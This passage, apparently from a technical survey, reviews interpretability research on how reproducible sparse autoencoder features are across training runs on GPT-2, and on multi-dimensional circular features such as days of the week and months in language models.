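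Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. They compared only the decoder directions, and counted a direction as reappearing in another run if any direction there had a cosine of at least 0.7 with it. By this looser criterion, about 52 percent of the directions reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent. Among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the best match for a given direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.14, so chance cannot explain such frequent matches.

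The share of unstable directions also depends on the type of autoencoder. It was only 0.3 percent with an older type that penalises the total activity of the latents, though that type's reconstructions were less accurate. The language model was the same in every run, so the differences between runs come from the autoencoders.

Taken together, however, the unstable directions covered nearly the same subspace in every run. They were also concentrated in fewer dimensions than the stable ones, though some of this difference is expected because there were fewer of them. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had generic directions and another 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the 80 directions reliably, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Different runs can therefore divide the same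 plane into different directions, although this does not prove that every unstable direction in GPT-2 has the same cause.

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the autoencoder training on a GPT-2 with random weights to separate the network's contribution from the autoencoder's. Very few directions were stable, but many latents still scored high on an automatic test of whether their meaning is easy to describe. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about such tests and suggests that random networks may preserve or even increase the sparse structure already in their input.

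Stable directions are therefore better evidence of something GPT-2 learned. They do not show that its feature directions are arranged non-randomly, because an autoencoder recovered almost all of the 3,200 random directions in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data.

### Features with more than one dimension

Some features are not well described by a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) consider features whose values are short vectors. They call such a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude could form a reducible feature if they varied independently. A position on a circle is irreducible because knowing one coordinate narrows down the other.

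They searched for such features by grouping the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary by their cosines. An autoencoder could reconstruct a circle with a few directions that span its plane, but several latents would then have to be active at once. The sparsity penalty instead favours many directions around the circle, with fewer active at a time. Neighbouring directions on the circle have large cosines. In GPT-2, they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in the correct order.

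If a network represents the seven days of the week as directions spaced evenly around a circle centred on the origin, it stores one two-dimensional feature. Neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62, far above the typical 0.036 for random directions in 768 dimensions, so someone who treated each day as a separate feature would wrongly conclude that the network stores the days with severe interference.

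Engels and colleagues therefore propose a version of the superposition hypothesis in which each irreducible feature has its own subspace, nearly orthogonal to the others. A network could place these subspaces at random even though the directions within each one are highly ordered, because random subspaces can be nearly orthogonal too. For two random planes in 768 dimensions, the largest cosine between a vector in one and a vector in the other is typically about 0.06.

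Engels and colleagues also changed the circular features inside Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They conclude from these experiments that the models use the circles to calculate with days and months, such as finding the day two days after Monday.

A circle in the dictionary can also arise from correlations between separate features, as with the months in Wikipedia. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether neighbours on the circle occur together more often. In one of their experiments, a small network learned to judge the relative positions of American cities from data in which each pair of cities appeared only once, so neighbouring cities did not occur together more often. A linear probe still explained 98 percent of the variance in the coordinates of cities it had not been fitted on. The network's accuracy fell from 98 to 93 percent when Prieto and colleagues kept only the directions that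 encode the coordinates, and to 22 percent when they removed those directions instead.
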